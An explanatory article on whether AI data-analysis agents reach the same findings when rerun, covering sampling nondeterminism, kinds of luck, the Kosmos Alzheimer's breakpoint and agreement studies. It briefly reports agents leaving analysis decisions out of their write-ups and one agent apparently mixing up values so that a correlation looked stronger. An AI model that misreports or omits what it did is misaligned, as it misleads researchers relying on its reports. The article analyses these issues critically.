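# Do AI data-analysis agents reach the same finding when rerun, and what does it show if they do?

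## Background: AI analysis agents, repeated runs and kinds of luck

An AI data-analysis agent, or analysis agent, is a language model that uses tools to analyze data. It receives a dataset and a question, writes and runs code, reads the output and reports a conclusion in prose. Some agents test a hypothesis written by a person. Others search a dataset for patterns, as the AI system Kosmos did when it reported an abrupt change in protein levels in neurons from people with Alzheimer's disease.

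A language model's output varies between runs, so an agent given the same data and question may give a different answer when rerun. The obvious check is to rerun the agent and see whether it reaches the same finding. How useful this is depends on why runs differ and on which kinds of false finding would appear in every run.

### From dataset to finding

In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents vary, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe an agent as a loop. Each round starts with a state, which consists of the user's goal, the conversation so far, any stored material, the available tools and the current files. The model generates text from this state, and the software around the model interprets the text as an action. For an analysis agent, the action is usually a piece of code to run. Running it returns an observation, such as a table, a plot or an error message, which is added to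 the state for the next round. An agent may repeat this loop dozens of times before it writes its report, printing the first rows of a file, counting missing values, fitting a model, fixing a line that crashed and fitting the model again.

Detailed instructions can still leave an agent many choices. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave each agent a hypothesis, a dataset and the exact quantity to estimate, plus a Python session, a command line and a file editor, and stopped it after 250 messages or an hour. Each agent made all the analytical decisions itself and had to return its code, a written report, an estimate, a p-value and a verdict on whether the analysis supported the hypothesis.

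One of their datasets concerns whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, charted the choices that agents made on it, and most of the examples in this list come from their chart:

- Cleaning: some players have no skin-tone rating. The agent can drop them or fill in an estimated value.
- Exclusions: the agent decides which other records to leave out, such as those that lack a player's position.
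- Variables: skin tone can enter as a continuous scale or as two groups, and if as two groups, the middle rating has to go somewhere. The agent also picks the other variables to adjust for.
- Model: several kinds of regression suit an outcome as rare as a red card.
- Test: there is more than one way to compute the standard error (the estimate's margin of uncertainty), and more than one rule for when a result counts as support.
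- Reporting: an agent that has fitted six models may describe one.

A run is one complete analysis by an agent, from a fresh start to a reported conclusion. Some papers call it a trajectory or a rollout. The run's analysis path is the full set of choices that leads from the data to the claim. The analysis space is the set of all defensible paths for one question and dataset. Six choices with three defensible options each make 3⁶ = 729 paths. A reader of the report sees only part of a run's path. Balaji and colleagues found that about 7 to 9% of decisions appeared in the code but not in the write-up.

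### Why two runs differ

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that the user or the provider fixes. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. Hydari and Iqbal work through a case with four candidate tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1 the leading token has a probability of 0.64, so more than a third of draws select something else. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the figure to 0.87, and raising it to 2 cuts it to 0.45. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces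 the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. In principle, then, anyone who controls the seed, the model, the software and the hardware can repeat a sampled run exactly. Users of commercial services control few of these.

At temperature zero the software always takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random, but runs can still differ. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the differences between runs to the way servers batch requests. A server processes many users' requests together, the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and that size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The resulting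 differences are minute, but they matter when the two highest-scoring tokens are almost tied, because, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, a change in the last digit can then change which one is chosen.

The AI company Thinking Machines sent one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". After the company rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected it, all 1,000 texts matched. Servers also store the computation for text they have already processed, and *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines how reusing it can alter an answer even when requests are not batched together.

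The code the agent writes is a separate source of variation. Many statistical procedures use random numbers to split data, fill in missing values or choose where a search starts. If the code sets no seed, the same script can produce different numbers each time it runs. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2025), Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues found that unspecified seeds were among the obstacles to reproducing published AI research, and noted that differences in hardware and supporting software can sometimes change a conclusion too.

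Small differences of this kind matter because they grow in an agent, where each step starts from the previous step's output. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects records marked "active" in one run and records marked "active" or "pending" in another. The queries differ by only a few tokens, but every later number is based on a different set of records. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, saw the same thing in a task on government appointments, where the models had to work out which appointments were repeats. How the code sorted the records and broke ties determined which appointment counted as the first, and how it treated missing department names determined which rows reached the final regression, though neither choice looks like a scientific decision.

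### Reproducibility, robustness and replicability

The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) distinguishes three ways a result can hold up when someone checks it. Reproducibility means getting the same result from the same data by the same method. Robustness means reaching the same conclusion from the same data by other defensible methods. Replicability means reaching the same conclusion from new data.

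Other writers use the words differently, and some reverse them. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, sorted the literature into authors who treat "reproduce" and "replicate" as synonyms, authors who use "reproduce" for the same-data check, and authors who call that check "replicate". In 2020 the computing society ACM swapped the two words in its scheme for certifying papers, as described in *New Changes to Badging Terminology*. The economists Anna Dreber and Magnus Johannesson use "reproducibility" more broadly. Their framework, which Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues adopt in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, uses the word for rerunning the original code, rewriting the code from the paper's description, and trying other reasonable choices on the same data. The Center for Open Science calls the last of these robustness.

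An agent's rerun doesn't fit any of these categories exactly. When a person reruns a finished script on the original data, the method is fixed, and a mismatch points to a mundane problem, such as the coding mistakes, transcription errors and faulty record keeping listed in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026). An agent that starts afresh writes a new script. If the new script uses the same analysis as the old one, the rerun tests reproducibility. If it uses a different analysis, the rerun is also a small test of robustness, though only against the alternatives that this agent tends to choose. Neither kind of rerun tests replicability, because the data are the same.

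The closest comparison may be with "repeatability" in the science of measurement, which means the precision of successive measurements made with the same procedure, operator and instrument under the same conditions. (The Center for Open Science instead uses the word as an umbrella term for its three checks.) Measurements can be highly repeatable and still inaccurate, as when a bathroom scale always reads two kilograms too heavy.

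### Four kinds of luck

Analysis agents report most findings with some statistics. The null hypothesis is the assumption that the effect being tested does not exist. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and the other assumptions of the test are true. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the sample by a procedure that would contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples.

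All three deal with one kind of luck, the luck of the sample. A finding from an agent can be lucky in four ways.

Sampling luck occurs when the patients, players or cells in a dataset happen to show a pattern that the wider population lacks.

Run luck comes from the agent's variability. The agent reported the finding on this run but would have reported something else on most others.

Path luck occurs when the chosen analysis path happens to favour the finding and other equally defensible paths do not. Bertran and colleagues compare p-values from many runs on one dataset, so the p-values differ because the analysis changes. Path luck can occur even when nobody is fishing for a result. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, who called the problem "the garden of forking paths", argued that an analyst who looks at the data, then chooses a test and runs only that test can still get a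 misleading p-value, because different data would have led to a different test.

Selection luck comes from producing many results and keeping one because it looks good. This can happen within a run, when an agent tries twenty comparisons and writes up the most striking one. It can also happen across runs, when a user runs the agent repeatedly and keeps the report whose conclusion they like best, which is easy when each run costs little.

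Luck depends on a draw that could have gone otherwise, such as the sample, the run, the path or the pick. An error, such as a misread column or a formula unsuited to the data, can give the same wrong answer every time. When Cui and Alexander asked one model to do their task in stages, it failed at the second stage in every attempt because its code mishandled a file path. That error was harmless because the code crashed, which made the problem obvious. If the code had run smoothly and printed the same plausible but wrong number each time, the runs would have agreed perfectly.

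### Five runs, one conclusion

Suppose a hospital has a file on 60 patients that lists 12 blood measurements taken from each patient before an operation and the number of days each took to recover. Someone gives the file to an agent five times, each time from a fresh start, and asks which measurement is associated with slow recovery. In all five runs, the agent answers ferritin, a protein that stores iron, with a p-value of about 0.01. The agreement rate, the share of runs that reach a given conclusion, is 100%.

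Run luck is now an unlikely explanation. If the agent had a one-in-five chance of reporting ferritin in any run, all five runs would report it about three times in 10,000 (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). Even with a one-in-two chance, all five would report it about 3% of the time.

Rerunning the analysis does not reduce sampling luck. Perhaps ferritin is unrelated to recovery in patients generally, and the slow healers among these 60 happened to have more of it. All five runs use the same data file, which would contain that coincidence, so adding more runs would not remove it.

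Agreement among the runs also doesn't rule out path luck if they all made the same choices. For example, all five might have followed a common rule of thumb and excluded two patients with extreme ferritin readings, when keeping those patients would have raised the p-value to 0.2. Either choice is defensible, but the agent habitually excludes such patients. Agreement would have been more informative if some of the runs had kept them.

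Selection can also produce a lucky finding, because each run tested all 12 measurements and reported the one with the smallest p-value. If none of the 12 were connected with recovery and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.01 or less would be 1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%, and the chance of at least one below the usual threshold of 0.05 would be 46%. Every run applied the same tests to the same data, so each ranked ferritin first, and the five reports repeat a single search.

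The runs could also all agree because they make the same error. For example, two laboratories might have measured the ferritin in different units, and the one whose units give larger numbers might have served the ward with the sickest patients. If every run read the column as a single scale, they would all find that high ferritin goes with slow recovery. Even 60 new patients would show the pattern, as long as their blood went to the same two laboratories.

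## The Kosmos breakpoint: one finding, rerun five times

The evidence for one published finding about Alzheimer's disease is much like that for ferritin. An AI system found a pattern in one dataset, and five further runs on the same data agreed with it. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes seven discoveries by the system of that name, built by Edison Scientific. The pattern is Discovery 6, a breakpoint in protein levels. The paper gives the wording of the rerun prompts, so we can work out what the five runs could have disagreed about.

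### The system

A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a broad objective, and Kosmos works on them in cycles for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it launches up to ten tasks, some for a data-analysis agent and some for an agent that searches the scientific literature. It stores summaries of their results in a shared record, which its developers call a world model, and uses the record to choose the next tasks. On average, the analysis agent runs 166 times and executes 42,000 lines of code, while the literature agent runs 36 times and reads 1,500 papers. Kosmos then writes three or four reports, in which every statement cites either a notebook of code or a publication.

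One Kosmos run contains about 200 smaller agent runs. The five reruns of the breakpoint analysis used only the data-analysis agent. Nobody has reported rerunning all of Kosmos on the Alzheimer's data to see whether it would find the breakpoint again.

### From neurons to a breakpoint

Tau is a protein that clumps together inside neurons in Alzheimer's disease, forming neurofibrillary tangles. Some neurons fill with tangles while their neighbours stay clear, and researchers at University College London wanted to know how the two differ. They stained slices of brain tissue with an antibody that marks abnormal tau, cut out individual neurons with a laser and pooled them in groups of 20, keeping neurons with and without tangles separate. They then measured the proteins in each pool with a mass spectrometer. *Spatial Single-Cell Proteomics Reveals Molecular Trajectories Of Tangle-Bearing Neurons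 In Alzheimer’s Disease* (Foiani, Bourdenx and colleagues, 2026) reports data on 44 pools from 10 men who died between the ages of 63 and 86, with about 5,000 proteins measured in a typical pool.

Each brain was sampled only after death, so the data contain no record of how any neuron changed. Pseudotime is a substitute for that record. An algorithm links each pool to the pools with the most similar protein profiles, then gives it a position based on its distance through these links from a chosen starting pool. Foiani and colleagues started from the pool that looked most clearly free of abnormal tau. Low pseudotime values are supposed to represent neurons near the beginning of the disease process, and high values neurons later in it. The amount of tau in a pool rises loosely with pseudotime (the correlation is 0.63).

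The researchers computed pseudotime before giving Kosmos the data. They asked it for mechanisms behind tau accumulation and for a sequence of events leading to it. Kosmos first compared the earliest third of the pools with the latest third. Among the proteins that were scarcer in the late pools, an unusually large share belonged to the extracellular matrix, the mesh of proteins that surrounds cells. The researchers had already found this in their own analysis.

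A comparison of early and late pools cannot show when the decline sets in. Kosmos therefore proposed that the matrix proteins decline slowly at first and then faster, with a breakpoint where the slope changes. To test this it needed one number per pool. An analysis of which proteins interact with which had singled out fibronectin, a matrix protein with links to several other affected pathways. Kosmos took the ten matrix proteins whose levels correlated most strongly with fibronectin and averaged them into a composite score. It then fitted a line made of two straight segments:

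score(t) = a + b·t, for t ≤ τ

score(t) = a + b·τ + c·(t − τ), for t > τ

Here t is pseudotime, τ is the breakpoint, and b and c are the slopes before and after it. The fitting procedure searches for the values that minimize the sum of squared errors. The fitted breakpoint was 0.5754, and the decline was 3.47 times as steep after it as before. The Davies test, which tests for a change in slope anywhere along the axis, gave a p-value of 0.017 against the null hypothesis of a single straight line.

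Mitchener and colleagues suggested that the matrix fails after tau accumulates, because the breakpoint comes a little after the point, at a pseudotime of about 0.5, where pools without tangles give way to pools with them. A decline in matrix proteins is not enough to support this order. The breakpoint must also be real and in roughly the right place, since a shift of 0.08 to the left would remove the gap.

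### The checks

The paper reports four checks on the finding.

| Check | Data | Reported result | Does it test the breakpoint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reruns of the data-analysis agent | The original pools | All five strongly supported the claim | Yes, but the prompt gave its position |
| Bootstrap | The original pools | Same conclusion | Yes |
| Sliding-window correlation | The original pools | Inflection at 0.57 | Yes |
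| Five agent runs on gene activity in single neurons | A separate published dataset | All five found a lower score in neurons with tangles | No |

The bootstrap re-estimates the breakpoint on many resampled versions of the data to see how much it moves. The sliding-window analysis orders the samples by pseudotime and computes the correlation between score and pseudotime in the first 20. It then moves along one sample at a time, repeating the calculation until it reaches the end. With 44 pools this makes 25 windows, each sharing 19 of its 20 samples with the next. A smooth curve through the 25 correlations had its inflection at 0.57, almost exactly where the two-segment line had put the breakpoint. The two methods use the same pools, scores and pseudotime, which limits how independent they can be.

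The paper gives two accounts of where the sliding window came from. The main text says the agent proposed both the bootstrap and the sliding window during the reruns, and people then validated them by hand. The Methods section says the team adapted the sliding window from an analysis for a different discovery in the same Kosmos output. So either an agent that already had the claimed breakpoint came up with another way to look for it, or someone picked the technique from a large body of other analyses. Neither account discredits the finding, but in both the method was chosen after the answer was known, so a reader would want to know how many other methods anyone tried.

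The fourth check is the only one that uses neurons from other people. The dataset records RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions for making a protein, in single neurons from people with and without Alzheimer's disease. The prompt named the ten genes and asked the agent to compare the score in three groups: neurons from controls, tangle-free neurons from patients, and neurons with tangles. The score fell from each group to the next in all five runs. The p-value for the comparison between the two patient groups was 2.75 × 10⁻⁹². A p-value that small suggests that the test counted every cell as a separate observation, although many cells come from the same donor, and so overstates the evidence.

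It is still good evidence for the decline. The donors, the laboratory and the type of molecule were all different, and RNA and protein levels don't always change together. When Foiani and colleagues compared the same RNA dataset with their own protein data for genes involved in cell death, they found slightly more RNA but less protein in neurons with tangles. The RNA and protein results for the matrix genes could have differed in the same way, but both showed a decline.

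However, this check doesn't test for the breakpoint. It compares three groups, which have no continuous axis along which a slope could change, and a score that fell at a steady rate would produce the same ordering. All the reported evidence for the breakpoint comes from the original pools.

### What the five reruns could have disagreed about

Each rerun on the original data was confirmatory, meaning the agent received the dataset and Kosmos's claim and was asked to test that claim. In an open rerun, the agent gets only the data and the question and has to find the answer itself.

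The claim in the prompt listed the ten proteins, said to average them, and stated that the score had "a significant breakpoint at 0.5754 where decline accelerated 3.47-fold". The agent therefore did not have to decide which pathway to study, which proteins to use, how to combine them, what to plot them against, or whether to look for a breakpoint. It could still choose its fitting software, statistical test, treatment of extreme values and standard for calling a claim supported. The paper gives the five verdicts and links to the analyses, but its text does not list the five breakpoint estimates or show how closely they agreed.

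Confirmatory reruns are good at catching one-off mistakes, which is useful for a system that writes 42,000 lines of code per run. In another part of the paper, an expert tried to reproduce a correlation that Kosmos had reported in mice and found that the agent had apparently mixed up the values for some of the animals, making the correlation look much stronger than it was. A new run with new code would probably not mix up the same animals. Five supporting verdicts therefore make it unlikely that the breakpoint came from a mistake like this, or from an agent misreporting its own output.

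The confirmatory reruns cannot show how often Kosmos would find the breakpoint without being told about it. Even if only one in twenty Kosmos runs on these data would report a breakpoint in the matrix proteins, all five reruns could still agree, because every prompt starts from the claim that the original run produced.

Telling the agent the expected answer may also influence its verdict. An agent whose first fit puts the breakpoint at 0.3 has a reason to look for a problem with that fit, while one whose first fit gives 0.57 has a reason to stop. One way to measure this would be to give some runs a false claim, such as a breakpoint at 0.35, or the same claim about ten unrelated proteins, and count how many the agent judges to be supported. Mitchener and colleagues report no such control. If the agent rejected most false claims, the five verdicts would be much stronger evidence.

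A rerun can fall anywhere between confirmatory and open. The team could have named the ten proteins and asked how their average changes with pseudotime, without mentioning a breakpoint. It could have named only the extracellular matrix and let each run pick the proteins, or given the agent only the original objective. Agreement is harder to get when the prompt reveals less, but it also rules out more.

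### Choices made before the reruns

The ten proteins were chosen using the same 44 pools that later supplied the evidence for the breakpoint. If fibronectin happened to fall faster in the later pools of this sample, the proteins most correlated with it would tend to share that chance pattern. Averaging ten of them would cancel much of their separate noise and make the shared bend clearer. Every rerun would then find the bend because each received those ten names. Using a list of matrix proteins from a reference database would have avoided this problem, as would choosing the proteins on half the donors and fitting the line on the other half.

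Pseudotime was also fixed. The algorithm used the full set of measured proteins, so the matrix proteins themselves helped determine the order of the pools. Ten proteins among 5,000 can't have contributed much directly, although they belong to a larger group that changes together. The spacing of the pools is a bigger concern. If the score drops by the same amount from each pool to the next, but the algorithm places the later pools closer together, the decline plotted against pseudotime will look steeper at the late end, and a two-segment line will have a breakpoint caused by the spacing. A run that accepts the supplied pseudotime can't detect this.

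People also chose which findings to present. The team ran Kosmos for 35 cycles on the Alzheimer's data and generated reports after cycles 8 and 35. They preferred the discoveries from cycle 8, which they thought formed "a more cohesive narrative". They wrote new titles and summaries based on the cycle 8 report, and Kosmos generated the final version from these summaries and the analyses from all 35 cycles. The paper does not report how prominent the breakpoint was in the cycle 35 report, which would help show whether the 27 further cycles built on the finding or made it less prominent.

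An average Kosmos report contains three or four narratives with about 25 claims each, or 75 to 100 claims in total. The five reruns began after Kosmos had chosen this pathway, these proteins and this type of model, and after people had chosen this finding from among many.

### Would Kosmos find it again?

Mitchener and colleagues list among Kosmos's limitations that independent runs may not converge on the same discoveries, and that the direction of its research is sensitive to how the user phrases the objective. In preliminary runs for three of the other discoveries (on brain metabolism in cooled mice, scarring of the heart, and type 2 diabetes), Kosmos also focused on different things and got different results depending on how people had processed the data beforehand. The paper does not show those runs.

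Edison treats this variability as partly useful. In the company's announcement, *Kosmos*, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) wrote that they often run the system several times on one objective to sample the different avenues it can take. They also warned that it often pursues findings that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant, and that longer runs make this more likely.

The paper does contain one rerun of the whole system from the original question. For Discovery 3, Kosmos analysed maps of neural wiring from five species and concluded that the number of connections per neuron follows a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the number follows a bell curve. It also found that a neuron's number of synapses grows as a power of its length. Human researchers had posted both results online before Kosmos ran, so the language models inside it might have learned them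 in training. The team reran Kosmos with older models, whose training data ended before the human researchers' paper appeared, and it found both results again.

This open rerun is stronger evidence than a confirmatory one would have been, because nothing in the instructions supplied the answer. But the patterns were also easier to find than the Alzheimer's breakpoint. They hold across most of eight datasets and show up in simple plots, whereas the breakpoint depends on a particular set of proteins in 44 samples.

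The breakpoint could still be real even if open reruns on the Alzheimer's data mostly reported something else, because data on 5,000 proteins contain many real patterns and a report has room for only a few. But a low agreement rate would show that Kosmos might have reported many other findings instead, and a p-value of 0.017 is weaker evidence when the finding is one of many candidates.

### Discovery 7: a looser claim and one dissenting run

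Discovery 7 went through similar checks, with a less detailed prompt and more new data. Kosmos analysed gene activity in the brains of mice aged 6 to 28 months to find out why neurons in the entorhinal cortex, where tangles first appear, are more vulnerable with age than similar neurons elsewhere in the cortex. It found that flippase genes become less active with age in the vulnerable neurons. Flippases are enzymes that keep certain fatty molecules on the inner side of the cell membrane. One of these, phosphatidylserine, acts as an "eat-me" signal when it reaches the outer side, and the brain's immune cells, the microglia, respond by engulfing the cell. Kosmos also found that genes for detecting and digesting such cells became more active in the microglia.

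The reruns were again confirmatory. Their prompt described a collapse of flippases in neurons, with microglia primed to engulf those neurons, but it gave no gene list or numbers. In each run, the agent therefore had to decide which genes to count and how to measure a collapse, which left more room for the results to differ than in Discovery 6.

All five runs on the original data supported the claim, as did all five on mouse data from another research group. The changes were smaller in the second dataset, perhaps because that group had sequenced whole cells, while the original data came from nuclei. Four of the five runs on human data supported the claim. For that test, the team kept only neurons from the upper layers of the cortex and compared people with no tangles to people at Braak stage II, when tangles have reached the entorhinal cortex.

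The new data for Discovery 7 test much the same claim as the original analysis, including its direction and the cell types involved, but the breakpoint in Discovery 6 was never tested that way.

All five runs used the same data and prompt, so the run with a different result must have differed because of something the agent did, either a defensible choice or a mistake. The paper does not explain which, and a person would have to read the code to find out. The human result is fragile if other defensible choices make it disappear, but a coding error in one run would hardly count against it.

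Five runs are also too few to distinguish a claim that every run would support from one that most would. If each run had an 80% chance of supporting a claim, all five would support it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). More runs might therefore have produced disagreement on the claims with perfect scores elsewhere in the paper.

### The follow-up papers

The Kosmos paper said that full studies of both datasets would follow. The study of Alzheimer's neurons, by Foiani and colleagues, appeared as a preprint on 29 April 2026, with two of Kosmos's developers among its authors. It credits Kosmos with the idea that proteins may change slope at particular points in the disease process, but does not report the breakpoint at 0.5754.

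The researchers adopted the idea but applied it differently. They measured 187 individual neurons from five of the ten brains and ordered them by how much tau each contained instead of by pseudotime. For each protein, they fitted lines with zero, one or two breakpoints and chose among them with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Most proteins followed a straight line, but about 250 did not. Those with a single breakpoint fell into an early group and a late group.

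The decline in matrix proteins also appears with this method, both in the pools and in the single neurons, where proteins connected with the matrix become scarcer as tau increases. But the preprint's discussion lists the extracellular matrix among the pathways that change consistently in one direction, in contrast to those whose course bends. It also says that matrix proteins are already altered in neurons with little tau, and interprets this as a sign that substantial changes come before the visible build-up of abnormal tau. The Kosmos paper had argued for the opposite order, based on the position of the breakpoint.

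This does not refute the claim, because the two analyses use different axes, and one fits single proteins while the other fits an average of ten. A single neuron also yields only about 1,700 measurable proteins, compared with 5,000 from a pool, so some of the ten may be missing from the single-neuron data. A matrix that starts to change early could also deteriorate faster later. Even so, the claim about a matrix breakpoint had been published about six months earlier, and the people who know the data best left it out of a paper that looked for breakpoints.

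According to the preprint's main text, Kosmos was given the data from single neurons, but according to its Methods and the prompt it reproduces, Kosmos was given the data from the pools. If the Methods are right, the single neurons were a partly independent test of the general idea of breakpoints, because the cells were new but came from some of the same brains.

The promised study of ageing mice by Bourdenx and colleagues does not seem to have come out by early December 2026. The nearest publication is a conference abstract from the same group, *Selective cellular vulnerability to aging‐related decline of proteostasis and tauopathy* (Duff, Bourdenx and colleagues, 2025), which is also about why these entorhinal neurons are vulnerable. Its explanation is that the neurons fail to step up their systems for maintaining and clearing proteins as they age. The abstract does not mention flippases,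 but it is only a page long and may draw on a different dataset, so the omission is only weak evidence against Discovery 7. Rodriques and Hinks wrote in November 2025 that laboratory experiments to test the flippase finding were under way.

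## Agreement between identical runs

All five reruns of the Kosmos breakpoint supported the claim. Runs can agree on the verdict, the sign of an estimate, its size or the analysis path behind it, and agreement on one doesn't guarantee agreement on the others. Five runs are also too few to measure the rate of agreement precisely, even when all five agree.

### What to compare

Suppose five runs on the hospital file estimate how many extra days patients with high ferritin take to recover. The estimates are 1.8, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.6 days, each with a standard error of 1.0. They have the same sign and are close together. But with 60 patients, an estimate must be about two standard errors from zero to reach a p-value of 0.05, so four of the estimates are significant and one is not. When an effect is near zero, runs can match on significance but differ in sign. Estimates of −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.3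 and 0.6 days all lead to the conclusion "no significant effect", but the first two link high ferritin to faster recovery and the other three link it to slower recovery.

An agent can also get the same numbers in every run and misjudge what they support. *NIBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on brain-imaging research, ran Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra three times each. According to the paper, the agents' errors of judgment came from how they weighed uncertainty after getting reproducible numbers. Claude made 18 judgments that were too certain and 11 that were too cautious, and on one claim it gave the same overconfident verdict in all three runs.

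The simplest measure is the agreement rate, which requires deciding beforehand what counts as the same conclusion. For the Kosmos breakpoint, a run might count as agreeing if it finds a significant change of slope at a pseudotime between 0.5 and 0.65.

Another measure is the share of runs that match the most common output. It can be used without naming a conclusion in advance, so it is useful for tables and other intermediate results. But it is strict, since one extra row makes two tables different. With ten runs, it also can't fall below 10%, even if every output is different.

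For estimates, the natural measure of agreement is the standard deviation between runs divided by the standard error from a typical run. In the first ferritin example this is 0.29/1.0, or 0.29. A ratio above 1 would mean that the choice of run changes the estimate more than sampling error does. Because all five runs use the same patients, averaging their estimates does not justify dividing the standard error by √5, even when the ratio is near zero.

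### How little five runs establish

Each fresh run of the same agent, with the same data and prompt, is like a random draw that has an unknown probability p of agreeing. The exact 95% (Clopper–Pearson) interval for p starts at the value that would produce at least the observed number of agreeing runs only 2.5% of the time. When all n runs agree, this lower limit is the solution to pⁿ = 0.025, which is 0.025^(1/n), or 0.48 for five runs.

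| Runs that agree | 95% interval for the agreement rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.29 to 1 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.28 to 0.99 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.48 to 1 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.69 to 1 |
| 20 of 20 | 0.83 to 1 |
| 100 of 100 | 0.96 to 1 |

An agent that supports the breakpoint only about half the time could therefore still give five supporting verdicts in five runs. The intervals for 4 of 5 and 5 of 5 also overlap heavily, so the one dissenting run on the human flippase data is weak evidence that this result is less stable than the others. It would take 72 unanimous runs to show that an agent agrees at least 95% of the time.

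The interval describes how often this agent would agree under these conditions, not the probability that the claim is true. If the agent misread the ferritin units in the same way in all 1,000 runs, the lower limit would be above 0.99 and the claim would still be false. The interval also does not cover other prompts. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) got different conclusions from the same data by changing only the beliefs the prompt assigned to the agent.

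### 480 attempts at a routine analysis

Cui and Alexander measured agreement on a task a manager might give a junior analyst. The data were 3,718 public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada, from 2013 to 2024. The models had to merge 12 yearly files, mark the reappointments, calculate each organization's reappointment rate for each year, regress that rate on the number of appointments, and draw a chart.

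They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2, Gemini Flash 3 and Gemini Pro 3 at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. (GPT-5-mini accepts no temperature setting, so it always ran at 1.) Each model received the task either in a single prompt or as five prompts in sequence. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 480 runs (6 models × 4 temperatures × 2 prompt formats × 10 runs).

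The models almost always produced files with the right structure. They finished more often with the single prompt than with the five-prompt version, where a failure at one stage stopped all later stages. Their output exactly matched a human analyst's least often at the stages where the code marked and counted reappointments.

For each combination, Cui and Alexander also calculated the share of attempts that matched the most common output. Attempts did not always match even at temperature zero, so using that setting does not remove the need to rerun the analysis. Their measure excludes attempts that produced no output, so a model that fails often can still look consistent.

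The regression estimates fell into clusters, which Cui and Alexander link to differences in how the code prepared the data. The slopes differed in sign and size, but most t-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error) were near zero, as in the human analysis. Most attempts would therefore have reached the same conclusion, that there was no significant relationship. With one prompt, a few t-statistics were large enough to change that conclusion, while with five prompts all were between −2 and 2.

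Because estimates can cluster, it helps to plot them before summarizing them. If half the runs give a slope near −1 and half give a slope near 1, the average is about zero, which describes none of the runs. A plot would show the two groups, which suggest that the runs differed in an analysis choice that someone can find in the code.

The experiment covers one task and one dataset, and the models wrote their scripts without seeing them run. An agent that inspects its own output could notice and fix a bad merge, which would bring runs closer together, but it could also find more decisions to make, which could make runs differ more. The results are therefore stronger evidence that identical prompts can produce different analyses than they are of how often this happens with today's agents.

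### A finance task that 164 human teams had done

High agreement can come from an agent's habits. Checking whether it does requires knowing what other competent analysts would have done. The Finance Crowd Analysis Project (#fincap) provides that comparison. In the human study, which Menkveld and colleagues published in 2024, 164 research teams tested the same six hypotheses on 720 million trades in EURO STOXX 50 index futures. Each hypothesis was that some feature of the market had not changed over time. Menkveld and colleagues called the variation between teams "nonstandard error", as a counterpart to the standard error that each team reports.

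In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) gave the task to a fixed version of GPT-5.2 dated 11 December 2025 and collected 158 runs. The data were confidential, so the model received only a description of them. It wrote code, the researchers' computer ran it, and the model revised the code if it crashed or left results missing.

The table shows the estimated change in percent per year. The width is the distance from the 10th to the 90th percentile, in percentage points.

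| Quantity | AI median | Human median | AI width | Human width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.2 | −1.1 | 7.5 | 27.3 |
| Realized spread (a trading cost) | −0.2 | 0.0 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| Clients' share of volume | −3.7 | −3.3 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Clients' realized spread | −0.8 | 0.1 | 16.2 | 27.1 |
| Clients' use of market orders | 0.5 | 0.0 | 120.2 | 2.5 |
| Clients' gross trading revenue | 1.0 | 0.0 | 11.5 | 248.5 |

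The AI estimates were less spread out than the human ones for five of the six quantities, and the two distributions differed statistically significantly for all but the realized spread. The human results had far longer tails. One team estimated that clients' realized spread had changed by about −6.3 million percent a year, while the lowest AI estimate was −96 percent. The difference is less consistent in the middle half of the results, where the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile was smaller for the AI estimates for three quantities, equal for one and larger for two.

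Huang and colleagues then compared the choices behind the estimates, focusing on market efficiency and clients' share of volume. For both, all 158 AI runs estimated change by fitting a linear trend to the levels of the variable. About 36% of human teams did the same, and most of the others averaged relative changes from one period to the next. No AI run removed extreme values or the periods when the market opened and closed, while 16% to 34% of human teams took each of these steps, depending on the step and the hypothesis. About a third of human teams analyzed the data day by day, but the AI runs almost never did.

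The difference in medians for market efficiency came mainly from the choice of trend model. That choice also explains much of the difference in spread, but here the AI runs' usual choice had the advantage of not averaging daily relative changes and compounding them over a year, which produces a biased and sometimes wildly negative estimate.

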